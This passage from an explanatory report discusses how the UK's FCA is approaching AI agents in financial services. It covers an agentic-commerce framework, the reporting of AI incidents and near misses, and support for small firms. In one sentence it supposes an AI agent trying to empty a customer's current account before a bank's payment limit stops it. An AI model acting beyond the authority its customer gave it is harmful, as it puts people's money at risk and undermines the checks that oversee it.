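In April, Rusu had said that agentic commerce, in which AI agents shop and pay for people, required "a fundamentally new approach". In October she promised that the FCA would work with industry, other regulators and the companies that build the most advanced models on a framework for agents. It would cover an agent's identity, the authority its customer has given it, accountability, and how it carries out transactions. The first three match the main parts of Mills's fifth recommendation. The FCA gave no deadline for the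 framework either.

The promise partly meets what payments companies wanted, but "accountability" could mean either keeping records that show which company made a mistake or deciding which company pays. The woman who lost £450 in the earlier savings example would need a decision on who pays.

On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations of firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy AI agents in financial services. Its audience is wider than that of the Consumer Duty, which applies to regulated firms. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*, reported that the FCA had warned firms to communicate transparently.

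Clearer wording from Bank B might have prevented the mistake in the savings example, but it would not have settled who should pay for it. An expectation also has less influence on a technology company that needs no FCA permission than on a bank, which the FCA can fine or restrict. The statement may still influence technology companies that want banks as customers, because a bank could write the expectations into its contracts.

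Rusu also said that major incident reporting should include significant AI failures and near misses. A near miss might be an agent trying to empty a customer's current account, only for the bank's payment limit to stop it. If the bank reported it, the FCA could warn other banks before the same agent succeeded elsewhere.

This would catch sudden failures better than slow ones. In the earlier example of 40 advice firms sharing a drafting tool, no single firm would be likely to find enough extra faults to report a major incident, so the FCA would still need the regular data Mills proposed.

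### Help for small firms

Small firms benefited mainly because the FCA chose not to add requirements in its October examples. A two-person advice firm doesn't have to produce new paperwork, and it can read the examples for free instead of paying a consultant to explain the Consumer Duty.

On 19 November the FCA (2026) launched another free resource, a platform that collects real examples of AI adoption from across financial services to help firms spot trends and opportunities. It called the platform a world first. A small firm could use it to see which tasks similar businesses give to AI. But to choose between two drafting tools, the firm would need to know how often each one leaves out a pension guarantee, and the examples won't necessarily include that.

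Other help was more general. Rusu's April speech invited firms that only the FCA regulates to express interest in its Scale-Up unit, which supports growing businesses and so is of little use to a two-person firm that wants to stay small. On 22 October Professional Adviser reported on an FCA guide to help small firms respond in a "proportionate" way, but the headline doesn't mention AI.

Small firms will need the simpler reporting and extra time that Mills suggested only if the FCA starts collecting regular data about their use of AI. Until then, their main burden is checking the tools they buy. The FCA could reduce that burden by testing the most widely used tools in its AI Lab.
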